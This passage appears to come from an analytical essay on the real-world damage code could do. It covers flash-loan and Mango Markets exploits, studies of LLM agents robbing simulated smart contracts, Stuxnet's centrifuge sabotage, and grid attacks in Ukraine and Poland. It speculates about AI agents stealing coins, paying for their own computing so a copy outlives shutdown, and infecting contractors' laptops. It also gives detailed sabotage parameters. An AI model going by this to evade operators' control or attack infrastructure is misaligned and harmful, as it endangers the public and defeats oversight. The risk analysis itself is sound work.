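Transactions on these blockchains are also atomic, which means that either every step takes effect or none does. This makes possible a flash loan, in which a contract lends a large sum to a stranger without security, on condition that the borrower repays it before the same transaction ends. Suppose a coin costs $1.00 on one exchange and sells for an average of $1.005 on another, and the lender charges 0.09 per cent. (The prices are invented.)

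| Step in the transaction | Borrower's dollars | Borrower's coins |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow $1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Buy coins on the first exchange at $1.00 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Sell them on the second at an average of $1.005 | 1,005,000 | 0 |
| Repay the loan and a fee of $900 | 4,100 | 0 |

If the second exchange pays an average of only $1.0005, the borrower ends up with $1,000,500 and owes $1,000,900. The repayment fails, so the network cancels every step and the lender keeps its money. The borrower loses only the small transaction fee.

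Most traders who do this are harmless and bring the two prices closer together. But the same loan lets a thief with almost no money exploit a flaw that would otherwise be profitable only for someone with millions. For the length of one transaction, the thief needs neither the broker nor the capital that a conventional exchange requires.

### Mango Markets

A thief can also exploit how a lending platform values its customers' holdings. Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts, let customers borrow against the current market value of their holdings. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. The software valued his holdings at the new price, and he borrowed about $110 million of other customers' cryptocurrency against them.

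In a hypothetical example, a platform lends up to half the value of a customer's holdings, so a customer with $10 million in tokens can borrow $5 million. If he pushes the token price up tenfold for half an hour, he can borrow $50 million, and he has no reason to repay it when the price falls back. Eisenberg did not need to break into anything, and he called what he did a legal trading strategy. He later returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

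In April 2024 a jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud, and he vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department could still retry the commodities charges.

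The acquittal depended on whether Eisenberg had lied. The platform measured the value of his holdings automatically, so he had made no false statement about it. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anybody to repay. An action can still be illegal when code allows it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed Eisenberg's trading on other platforms by its effect on the wider market, and what Mango's code permitted was no defence there.

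Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that Mango's algorithm was no different from the software banks use to approve loans, and that people controlled the platform and had paused it in response to Eisenberg (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*). Eisenberg was by then serving four years for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him.

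Under this ruling wire fraud requires a false statement, which a program that drains a smart contract may never make.

### AI agents tried on smart contracts

Smart contracts suit LLM agents for the same reasons that company networks do, and researchers can also measure the result in money. In a study Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, they made a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, gave an agent the contract's code, and allowed it 60 minutes to write a program that would take the money. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent's balance grew.

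Ten models, with eight attempts each, together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of the models had probably read about these thefts in training, so Xiao and colleagues separately counted the thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Three models together succeeded on 19 of these, about 56 per cent, worth up to $4.6 million, with 92 per cent of that value coming from two contracts.

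Xiao and colleagues inferred that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own. This claim is too broad because they excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception. Each agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which in Ether would have been worth billions of dollars at 2025 prices. A real attacker could replace some of that money with flash loans, but not all of it.

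Contracts known to have been robbed are easier targets than contracts picked at random, so Xiao and colleagues tested whether agents could find new flaws. They ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two, worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5, one of the two models, cost $3,476, which left a simulated profit of $218.

The agents found real flaws in two contracts. One contract had a function that was supposed to estimate a customer's reward but credited the caller with new tokens each time it was used. The other let anyone collect certain fees if no one had been named to receive them. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk in the first contract. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a thief independently found it and stole about $1,000, which suggests that an AI trying to steal this way would compete with other thieves for the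 same flaws.

Later tests give conflicting results about how capable the agents are. In OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at exploiting flaws that human auditors had found, while GPT-5, from about six months earlier, scored 33.3 per cent. The agents worked on a clean local blockchain instead of a copy of a live one. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the test's data and reported that at least four flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited in practice.

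Peng and colleagues then tried agents on 22 thefts that happened after the models came out. In a detection test the best agent spotted 65 per cent of the flaws, but no agent completed a theft in 110 attempts. The agents had to gather the blockchain's data and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, without hints. Peng and colleagues concluded that human auditors remain necessary. One of them works at BlockSec, a security firm, and another was an intern there, but the count of failed attempts is not a matter of opinion.

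Two months later, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a much stronger result. It updated the December test with 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. The paper estimated simulated revenue had been doubling every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5.

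The newer model and the test's set-up probably both explain part of the gap between none and twelve. In the December version of Anthropic's test, agents received the contract's code, data about its holdings, a large starting balance and eight tries. A real thief can have eight tries too, since a failed simulation costs little and alerts nobody. The doubling time deserves less weight, because with so few contracts, a single one with large holdings can change the total by millions.

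*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, covers 541 past incidents. The researchers told the agents which function was faulty and what kind of mistake it contained, then measured how much of the original thief's profit they could reproduce. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7 per cent and took $57.4 million in simulation across 200 cases, at a running cost of $2.39 per case. The original thefts had a median profit of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million, so an attacker might make many small thefts before a large one.

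Flaws in smart contracts look harder to repair than to exploit. The same agent completed only 23.4 per cent of the patches. Huang and colleagues also found that only 153 of the 541 incidents involved contracts whose owners could replace the code. For the others, finding the flaw early would help the owners only if they could move the money out before a thief did.

### What a thief can do with the coins

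A thief who robs a smart contract has the coins within seconds and can keep them at an address nobody else controls, without needing a bank branch like the one on Jupiter Street, though spending them is harder.

Tether and Circle, which issue the largest stablecoins (coins meant to stay worth one dollar), can freeze those coins at any address. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it, so a quick thief exchanges stablecoins for ether, and a program could do that in the same transaction as the theft. Blockchain payments are also not always final. After the Balancer theft, the people who run Gnosis Chain, one of the affected networks, changed its software to recover $9 million, DL News reported.

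The ledger is also public. Anyone can follow stolen coins from address to address, and companies such as TRM Labs sell that service to exchanges and the police. Exchanges that turn coins into dollars generally have to check who their customers are. Thieves get round these checks with false documents or brokers who do not ask questions. Even experienced thieves have used people to convert stolen coins. In March 2020 the American Treasury imposed sanctions on two Chinese men who, it said, had laundered more than $100 million in cryptocurrency for the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers whom American officials also blame for the Bangladesh Bank theft.

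Buying goods and hiring staff raise the same difficulty. A supplier of laboratory equipment wants a company name, a delivery address and someone to sign for the parcel. An AI could hire freelancers by message, since some accept cryptocurrency from clients they have never met, but any of them can refuse the work or report it.

An AI might not need goods or staff, however. Some hosting companies sell computing time online for cryptocurrency, and a program that paid for its own computers could keep a copy running after its operators switched off the original.

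The steps exist separately, but there is little evidence for the whole sequence. OpenAI wrote that it expects agents' payments in stablecoins to grow, but that forecast is about legitimate business. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks. In Anthropic's December study, GPT-5's simulated thefts earned 6 per cent more than its computing cost. This was the closest the study came to a program that covers its own costs, but the researchers paid for the computing and chose the contracts. The agent could not have repeated the profit by searching the same 2,849 contracts again, because it had already found what it could there.

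Stealing computing time directly may be easier than stealing coins to buy it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face stole computing time from a Modal customer. But the owner of a hijacked computer can shut the intruder out, and a hosting company can cut off a customer who pays with stolen coins.

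## Stuxnet: code that broke centrifuges

Stuxnet changed how machines ran, whereas the programs in the earlier cases changed records such as passwords, prices and account balances. Its builders wrote it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and it probably did so in 2009 and 2010. American newspapers have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

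Most of what outsiders know about Stuxnet comes from people who took the code apart. *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the antivirus company Symantec, describes the software. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, combined the code with what he could learn about the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear programmes, estimated how many centrifuges Iran lost.

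### What the plant does

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that reactors and bombs need. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. To raise the share of uranium-235, a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a centrifuge. This is a tall cylinder with an inner tube, the rotor, that spins about a thousand times a second. The spinning pushes the heavier molecules harder towards the wall, so the gas nearer the centre contains a little more uranium-235.

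One centrifuge enriches uranium gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. At the time of the attack, a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

Iran's IR-1 centrifuge came from an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen. It broke often, and officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, put losses at up to 10 per cent a year. Iran made up for this by building many spares and adding an elaborate safety system. If a centrifuge vibrates, valves cut it off from its neighbours. If the pressure in a stage then rises, another valve lets gas out.

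At Natanz, Siemens industrial controllers ran the motors and this safety system, so anyone who could rewrite the controllers could interfere with both. The household boiler described earlier, by contrast, had a cut-out that worked independently of the network.

### Closing the valves

Langner found two separate attacks in the code. The older one raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec, traced this attack back furthest, finding that it was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. Somebody submitted a copy to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it.

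The code placed itself between the plant's own control program and the sensors and valves. Most of the time it passed signals along unchanged. When an attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them back in a loop to both the control program and the operators' screens. It then closed the valves that let gas out of the cascade, while more gas kept flowing in. It also kept the relief valves shut, probably by making the pressure sensors give false readings, though Langner was not certain of this step.

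The false readings misled the operators and kept the automatic alarms from going off, because both relied on the same sensors. A hardwired pressure switch that bypassed the controllers would not have received the false readings.

The rising pressure could have turned the gas solid and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the code monitored the machines and stopped before that point. Langner concluded that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early, so that the damage would look like the plant's usual trouble. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) also judged that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

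The effect of the pressure attack at Natanz is unclear, and Langner noted that no information is available on how many of the plant's controllers the code infected. The pressure attack code was incomplete and could not run in the versions Symantec first examined.

### Changing the speed

The newer attack, from 2009, was simpler. It targeted the frequency converters, the power supplies that set how fast each motor turns. One hertz here means one turn of the rotor per second.

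According to Symantec, the code first spent about 13 days checking that the motors were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then ordered them up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, in a sequence lasting 50 minutes, it ordered them down to 2 hertz and then back up to 1,064, the IR-1's intended speed. After another 27 days the cycle started again.

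Langner showed that Stuxnet replayed old readings only during its pressure attack, though popular accounts often say it did so while the rotors sped up. During the speed attack, the code suspended the plant's own control program, which normally updated the stored speed values. Any screen that displayed those values would therefore have kept showing the last normal figure. Operators could still have heard dozens of machines slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

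Extra speed breaks a rotor because the wall has to hold itself together against its own motion. For a thin spinning tube the stress in the wall is

σ = ρv²

where ρ is the density of the metal and v is the speed at which the wall moves. The wall speed is proportional to the number of turns per second, so the stress grows with the square of the frequency. Going from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz multiplies it by (1,410 ÷ 1,064)², which is about 1.76, an increase of 76 per cent.

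Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that the aluminium rotor fails at a wall speed of about 440 to 450 metres per second. Stuxnet's command to run at 1,410 hertz would have brought the rotor to 443 metres per second. But the code raised the converters' frequency gradually, by about a third of a hertz per second, so 15 minutes might not have been long enough to reach that speed. The stress figures below are based on the rule that stress rises with the square of wall speed.

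| Rotor frequency | Wall speed (metres per second) | Stress compared with 1,064 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| 1,007 hertz, at which Iran often ran the machines | 316 | 90% |
| 1,064 hertz, the intended speed | 334 | 100% |
| 1,324 hertz, reached after 15 minutes from 1,007 | 416 | 155% |
| 1,381 hertz, reached after 15 minutes from 1,064 | 434 | 168% |
| 1,410 hertz, the speed the code ordered | 443 | 176% |

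A rotor that reached only 1,324 hertz would have experienced about 88 per cent of the stress expected to break it. It might still have broken, because rotors shake violently at certain resonant speeds, and one of these may lie between the rotor's normal speed and the top of that range.

The slow part of the cycle also relied on resonance, because a slowing rotor passes through the critical speeds below its normal one. Langner thought the centrifuges came almost to a stop, but Albright and colleagues thought they might have slowed by less than 200 hertz in the 50 minutes.

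### How many machines

IAEA inspectors counted centrifuges at Natanz every few months. Their February 2010 report showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. At the usual loss of up to 10 per cent a year, a plant of that size would lose up to about 180 in two and a half months, so normal losses could not explain the replacements.

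Stuxnet is the best explanation for the centrifuge failures, but the evidence is circumstantial. The code looked for groups of 164 machines and returned them to the exact speed intended for the IR-1 centrifuge. Iranian officials also admitted that foreign software had reached the country's nuclear sites. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic energy agency said his staff had caught it before it did harm.

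Albright and colleagues also considered whether a bad batch of parts was to blame, though this would not easily explain why the machines had run for so long before failing. They could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of frequency converter that the code looked for. A safety system outside the code's control may have saved some machines by emptying the gas from them. No one outside Iran has shown that all the centrifuges Iran removed were broken.

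Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme was smaller than one would expect from the number of centrifuges lost. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a summary of press reporting, says that hundreds of new machines arrived to replace the lost ones. It quotes the Institute's draft finding that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not stop or even delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

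Langner estimated that Stuxnet set Iran back two years, but he published no calculation. He argued that breaking every machine at once would not have caused a longer delay, because in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage.

### What the attack needed besides code

A program that can send any command to a controller still needs knowledge of the physical process to choose a harmful one. Stuxnet's command to spin centrifuges at 1,410 hertz was damaging only because an IR-1 rotor breaks at about that speed. The same command might be harmless to another kind of motor.

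The builders of Stuxnet needed four things that no programmer could supply from a desk.

The attackers needed information about the particular plant they were targeting. The speed attack started only if the code found enough frequency converters from Vacon, a Finnish company, or Fararo Paya, an Iranian one. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew which converters it used, which the IAEA did not know despite its regular inspections. The information also had to be current. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the pressure attack useless.

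Langner worked out much of the plant's layout from Iranian television footage and from press photographs of Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit. The control screens were readable in the photographs. Iran's engineers were proud of the plant and showed it off.

Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers worked on Stuxnet for about six months, not counting testers and managers. The attackers also needed people who understood centrifuge rotors and gas pressure. Langner expected that the team drew on people who had earlier sabotaged Iran's programme by supplying it with faulty parts. He estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

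Symantec thought the attackers must have built a copy of the control equipment to test the code on. Langner argued that they must also have run a working IR-1 cascade with real uranium hexafluoride in it, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. This is an inference from the code's complexity. It fits a *New York Times* report, quoted in Schneier's *More Stuxnet News*, in which unnamed experts said Israel had tested the code's effectiveness on nearly identical centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site.

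Finally, the attackers needed a way to get the code inside. Natanz's control systems had an air gap, meaning they were not connected to the internet, so a physical device, such as a laptop or a USB stick, had to carry the code in.

### Who carried it in

Langner found that the older version of Stuxnet could not spread far on its own. Somebody had to install it on a computer used to program the controllers, or pass on a USB stick with an infected project file. The 2009 version copied itself between computers on the same network and onto USB sticks. Langner suggested that by then the attackers might have lost direct access to the plant's staff or equipment.

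Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, all infected between June 2009 and May 2010. This suggests that the attackers infected companies around the plant and waited for somebody to carry the code in. Langner thought contractors did this unknowingly, on laptops that were less well protected than the plant but that they were allowed to connect there. Symantec called its own account speculation. It also thought a thief might have had to enter the offices of two neighbouring companies to steal the digital certificates that made Stuxnet's files look legitimate.

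In 2019 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and Yahoo News reported that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an Iranian engineer, who gathered information about Natanz and helped get Stuxnet inside. In 2024 *de Volkskrant* instead identified the agent as a Dutch engineer and reported that he had installed a water pump carrying the code.

These reports are plausible but not firm, because they depend largely on unnamed intelligence sources and disagree about the agent's nationality. The pump is also an odd carrier, since the early version infected computers that ran Siemens's programming software. A pump would have been of use only if an infected computer or file came with it. Langner's analysis supports the claim that a person brought in the first version, but it doesn't establish who that person was or whether he knew what he was carrying.

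An AI in the attackers' place would not necessarily need a willing accomplice. It could infect a contractor's laptop over the internet and rely on the contractor to carry the infection into the plant unknowingly. This is slower and less certain than having an agent inside, and it leaves traces. A small Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in June 2010, and the operation was soon public. By September the worm had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, largely because contractors and their clients connected their networks to one another.

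### What the case proved

Engineers had already shown under controlled conditions that code could damage equipment. Stuxnet did so "in the wild", as Segal put it in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*. People disagree about how easily anyone could do it again.

Langner thought that copying Stuxnet's method would be much cheaper than inventing it. Much of the original expense came from the builders' choice of a unique, secret target and their wish to go unnoticed. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could save most of the cost of hiding. Power stations and chemical plants also use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an engineer who knows one plant knows a good deal about others. Such engineers are easy to recruit because they are poorly paid. Langner conceded that hitting a single electrical substation would achieve little, but thought hitting many at once could bring down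 a grid. He expected specialists to package the difficult parts into tools that less skilled people could use. He therefore concluded that such attacks did not require the resources of a state.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He argued that turning software into a weapon is complicated, which makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people assume, and that the advantage goes slightly to states that are already powerful. He was disputing a common view that cyberattacks help the weak against the strong, favour attackers over defenders, and go unpunished because nobody knows who is responsible. He also argued that states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence is working. A government that fears the consequences of bombing a plant may settle for quiet sabotage, and the same fear limits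 how far the sabotage can go.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security, estimated in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that Stuxnet cost the attackers more than defending against it cost Iran. This undercuts the belief that attacking is always cheaper than defending. But she also estimated that each side valued its goal at about a hundred times what it spent, so cost probably did not drive either side's decisions. Her findings therefore give little reason to expect that expense would deter a determined state, and are more relevant to attackers with small budgets.

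The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Lindsay and Slayton asked what a state gains from such an attack, and a programme that replaces its broken machines within months has lost little. Langner asked whether somebody could break the machines. Lindsay's doubts about strategic gain are little reassurance against an attacker who only wants to cause damage, although his point about complexity still applies.

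Langner's forecast is also easier to check now than it was in 2013, because attackers have since targeted electricity networks. According to a Hertie School notice for one of his talks, Lindsay's later work described Stuxnet more as one part of two decades of covert campaigns than as a single event. That makes Stuxnet look more like the product of intelligence agencies' long experience than a blueprint outsiders could use.

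### What more capable software could supply

An AI that programs well could take over much of the desk work, including the programming that took five to ten developers six months. Much of the concealment that made Stuxnet expensive was also programming. Agents in the tests described earlier already write working attacks on ordinary software, but controllers are less familiar to them, and researchers have only recently begun to test AI systems on such equipment. An AI could also study equipment manuals, job advertisements and television footage faster than Langner's team did, and in more languages.

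A simulation can instantly apply the square rule to a rotor, and an attacker can check that the commands work on a copy of the control equipment. But Albright and colleagues had the actual commands, the strength of the metal and the rotor's dimensions, and they could not say whether 15 minutes would break the machine. That depended on how fast Iran was running it, the exact resonant speeds and whether the safety system activated. A better reasoner with the same information would also need more measurements to answer the question.

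An attacker could steal some of those measurements. Symantec suggested that an insider or earlier malicious software might have taken the plant's design documents. An AI could break into a contractor's office network to look for such documents. Theft would not help with facts that nobody has written down, or with a plant whose operators keep changing it.

Software can do least to remove the need for tests on real machines. These tests take centrifuges, uranium gas and time, and a test of gradual wear cannot run faster than the rotors wear. This is Kelly's point about experiments, and it holds far better here than it did for hacking. An attacker could skip the tests and accept a high chance of failure, but a failed attempt may alert the operators and close off the attacker's access. Langner's suggestion of hitting many similar plants solves part of this problem, because an attacker who does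 not need any particular plant to fail can tolerate mistakes. It works only where plants are alike, and there was no plant matching Natanz on which an attacker could practise unnoticed.

An air gap also takes away the quick feedback that makes LLM agents effective on ordinary networks. The computers that programmed Natanz's controllers were probably not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet's builders had to put everything the sabotage required into the code in advance. They could send updates only slowly, through infected computers and USB sticks, and Iran cut off their communication with infected machines in August 2010. An industrial controller is far too small to run an LLM. An AI could write the code and improve it between deliveries, but it would learn what happened inside the plant only when somebody carried data out.

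## Attacks on power grids in Ukraine and Poland

Electricity companies are easier to reach than Natanz was because they run hundreds of scattered sites from a few control rooms over network connections. In December 2015 hackers used such connections to enter the control systems of three Ukrainian companies and switch off the power to about 225,000 customers. Attackers have tried again several times since. They have cut the power more than once but have not wrecked a generator or a large transformer in any of the attacks described here.

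### Breakers and relays

Power stations feed high-voltage lines, and substations lower the voltage in steps before the electricity reaches homes. Circuit breakers, which are switches strong enough to interrupt the full current, connect and disconnect the lines. An operator opens a breaker by clicking on it on a control room screen. The command goes to a remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation that operates the breaker and reports back. Most substations have no staff, but a crew sent there can usually operate the breakers by hand.

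A protective relay opens breakers without waiting for an operator. It measures the current and voltage on a line, and when it detects a fault, such as a fallen tree touching the wire, it orders the breaker to disconnect the line. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, says the relay has only milliseconds to do this. If the relay acts too late, the fault current can injure people, start fires or destroy expensive equipment.

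Old relays were mechanical and could not be reached over a network, but modern ones are computers whose settings engineers can often change remotely. The grid's main safety system can therefore be open to tampering, as the one at Natanz was.

### The Aurora test

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, showed that someone who controls a relay can destroy the machine connected to it. Their test, called Aurora, used a grid-connected diesel generator of about 2 megawatts.

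Voltage on an American grid swings back and forth 60 times a second, and a generator has to turn in step with that rhythm. The engineers used a digital relay to disconnect the generator briefly and reconnect it after it had drifted out of step. The voltage across the breaker at the moment of reconnection is

ΔV = 2V sin(δ ÷ 2)

where V is the normal voltage on each side and δ is how far apart the two sides are, with 360 degrees making a full cycle. When the sides are in step, the difference is zero and nothing happens. At 60 degrees it equals the full normal voltage, and at 180 degrees it is twice that. The resulting surge of current wrenches the generator back into step, and the shaft takes the strain.

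The engineers repeated this several times, and the generator shook, smoked and failed. The test took about three minutes, including pauses to inspect the damage.

Aurora showed that digital commands alone can break heavy electrical machinery. But the laboratory owned the generator, knew its settings and had no operators trying to save it. Many installations also have a check that keeps a breaker open while the electricity on its two sides is out of sync, so an attacker would need to find a site without that check or disable it.

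### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:35 p.m. on 23 December 2015, substations belonging to Kyivoblenergo, a regional distribution company, began to disconnect. Two other regional companies came under attack within half an hour. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security warnings, and SANS, a security training institute, used public sources and SANS's own technical work to reconstruct the attacks in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

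The attackers had started more than six months earlier, with emails to office staff. The attached documents installed spying software on the computers of people who opened them and agreed to a prompt. The attackers then used stolen passwords to enter the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required only a password. They had to learn three control systems, because each company used a different one.

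On the day, the attackers took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and caused the blackout by opening the breakers through the ordinary control screens. E-ISAC and SANS rejected the claim in some early accounts that malware caused it, because none of the malware contained the components needed to cause an outage.

The attackers put much of their effort into delaying the recovery. They corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so control room operators couldn't close the breakers even after they regained control of their computers. They also erased computers, interfered with at least one company's backup power supply and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. E-ISAC and SANS judged with high confidence that the attackers had tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

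The companies switched to manual operation. Kyivoblenergo's substations were back after three hours, while SecurityWeek reports that the longest outages that day lasted up to six. The number of substations affected is uncertain. E-ISAC and SANS list 30 at Kyivoblenergo alone, but give "at least 27" for all three companies, which they thought was too low.

E-ISAC and SANS rated the impact on the whole Ukrainian grid as low because the outage was short and affected a very small share of consumers. Two months later, however, the companies were still running their networks under restrictions, according to an American government alert.

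### Kyiv, December 2016

A year later, attackers hit the transmission grid, which carries power over long distances to companies like Kyivoblenergo. At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, a substation belonging to the national grid operator, Ukrenergo, lost power. About a fifth of Kyiv's residents also lost power, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). Slowik (2018) noted in a conference presentation that the operator switched to manual control and began restoring supply within 30 minutes.

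This time a program sent the commands. The Slovak antivirus company ESET called it Industroyer, and Dragos called it CRASHOVERRIDE. It could produce commands in the formats that substation equipment accepts, so nobody had to click on breakers at an operator's screen. People had still broken into the network and prepared the program for that site. Slowik's presentation listed how they got in as an unanswered question.

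Software of this kind is easier to reuse than a person's skill with one company's screens. Dragos warned in *CRASHOVERRIDE*, published in June 2017, that the malware's makers had built it as a framework they could adapt for other countries' grids. Dragos expected outages from an attack on several sites at once to last hours or a few days, because crews could go back to manual operation.

### Slowik's reassessment

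The Kyiv attack looked like a step backwards because it used a more sophisticated tool than the previous year's attack but caused a shorter blackout. In a 2019 paper, Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, argued that the blackout was only the first stage of an attack on the protection system, and that the later stages failed.

On his reading, the attack had four parts:

1. The program opens the breakers and the substation goes dark.
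2. It erases files on the control computers, so that operators can neither see the state of the equipment nor command it.
3. It disables the protective relays by exploiting a known flaw in them.
4. The operators hurry to restore supply by hand and reconnect the lines without knowing that the relays no longer work. An overload or fault that a relay would normally have cut off within milliseconds now damages the equipment.

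The attack on the relays failed because the tool contained errors, including wrongly written addresses, and its messages never reached them. The program also opened fewer breakers than its makers seem to have intended. Dragos, summarising the paper, described the relay attack as a final phase meant to make physical destruction possible.

Slowik's explanation accounts for a component that otherwise had no obvious use, since disabling a relay neither causes a blackout nor delays recovery much. But he inferred the component's purpose from code that failed, which isn't enough to establish what the attackers hoped would happen next. Dragos itself had suggested in 2017 that the attack might have been a trial run.

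The relay attack might have caused no damage even if it had worked. Damage also required an overload or a fault while the relays were down, and grid engineers normally arrange for other relays further up the line to act if the nearest one fails. The plan relied on operators creating dangerous conditions by mistake while restoring power manually. This is still the most worrying feature of the case, because manual restoration had been the operators' best defence in 2015.

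### Blackouts during a war

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers built Industroyer2, a simpler version of the Kyiv program. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, an American programme for protecting energy systems, describes a failed attempt in April 2022 to black out part of the country with Industroyer2 and software that erases data.

A different method worked that October. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes an intrusion that their company, Mandiant, investigated and attributed to Sandworm, a group that works for Russian military intelligence. The group was inside the victim's network by June 2022 and later reached the system that controlled its substations. On 10 October it used one of the outdated control software's own tools to send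 commands, probably to open breakers. Mandiant could not recover the commands, but it confirmed that the power went out.

Proska and colleagues did not publish how many customers lost power. SC Media reported that the outage lasted less than a day. Two days after the blackout, Sandworm erased data on the victim's office computers but not on the control system. Proska and colleagues found this odd, because the group had been trying to cover its tracks on the control system, and they suspected poor coordination between teams.

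The blackout coincided with the first of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. A file on the system suggests that the attack was ready 17 days earlier, so the group may have waited for the strikes, but Proska and colleagues lacked the evidence to establish a link. John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, thought the attack was meant to have a psychological effect, but people in a city under missile fire seem unlikely to have noticed that hackers had caused one of the outages.

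The blackout in Caracas in January 2026, while American forces were seizing President Nicolás Maduro, presents a similar difficulty. President Trump hinted that American expertise had turned off the lights. Public accounts do not reliably separate the effect of a cyberattack from that of the air strikes, and nothing as detailed as the Ukrainian investigations shows what code did there. At most, the blackout is an example of a cyberattack supporting armed force.

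### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, cyberattacks hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers demanded no ransom and aimed only to destroy.

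Each farm had a device that let engineers connect from the internet with only a password. The attackers got in through these devices, possibly because companies in the industry often reuse passwords at several sites. Much of the farms' equipment still had its factory password. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some remote terminal units, deleted the files on others and reset the communication devices.

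The attack destroyed the grid companies' ability to monitor and control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating because wind turbines do not need that connection to turn. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. At two sites, the attackers also deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and would not restart. No significant fault seems to have occurred before staff could replace the relays. The attackers who targeted Kyiv nine years earlier had apparently wanted to do something similar.

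At the large heating plant, the attackers ran a program that erases data. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the program on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly altered version the same day, which also failed.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did lose equipment for a while. The plant at first blamed engineers from contractors working on site, and CERT Polska took more than three months to work out what had happened. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack from a wind farm into a private mobile-phone network that the grid company used for its remote equipment. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password.

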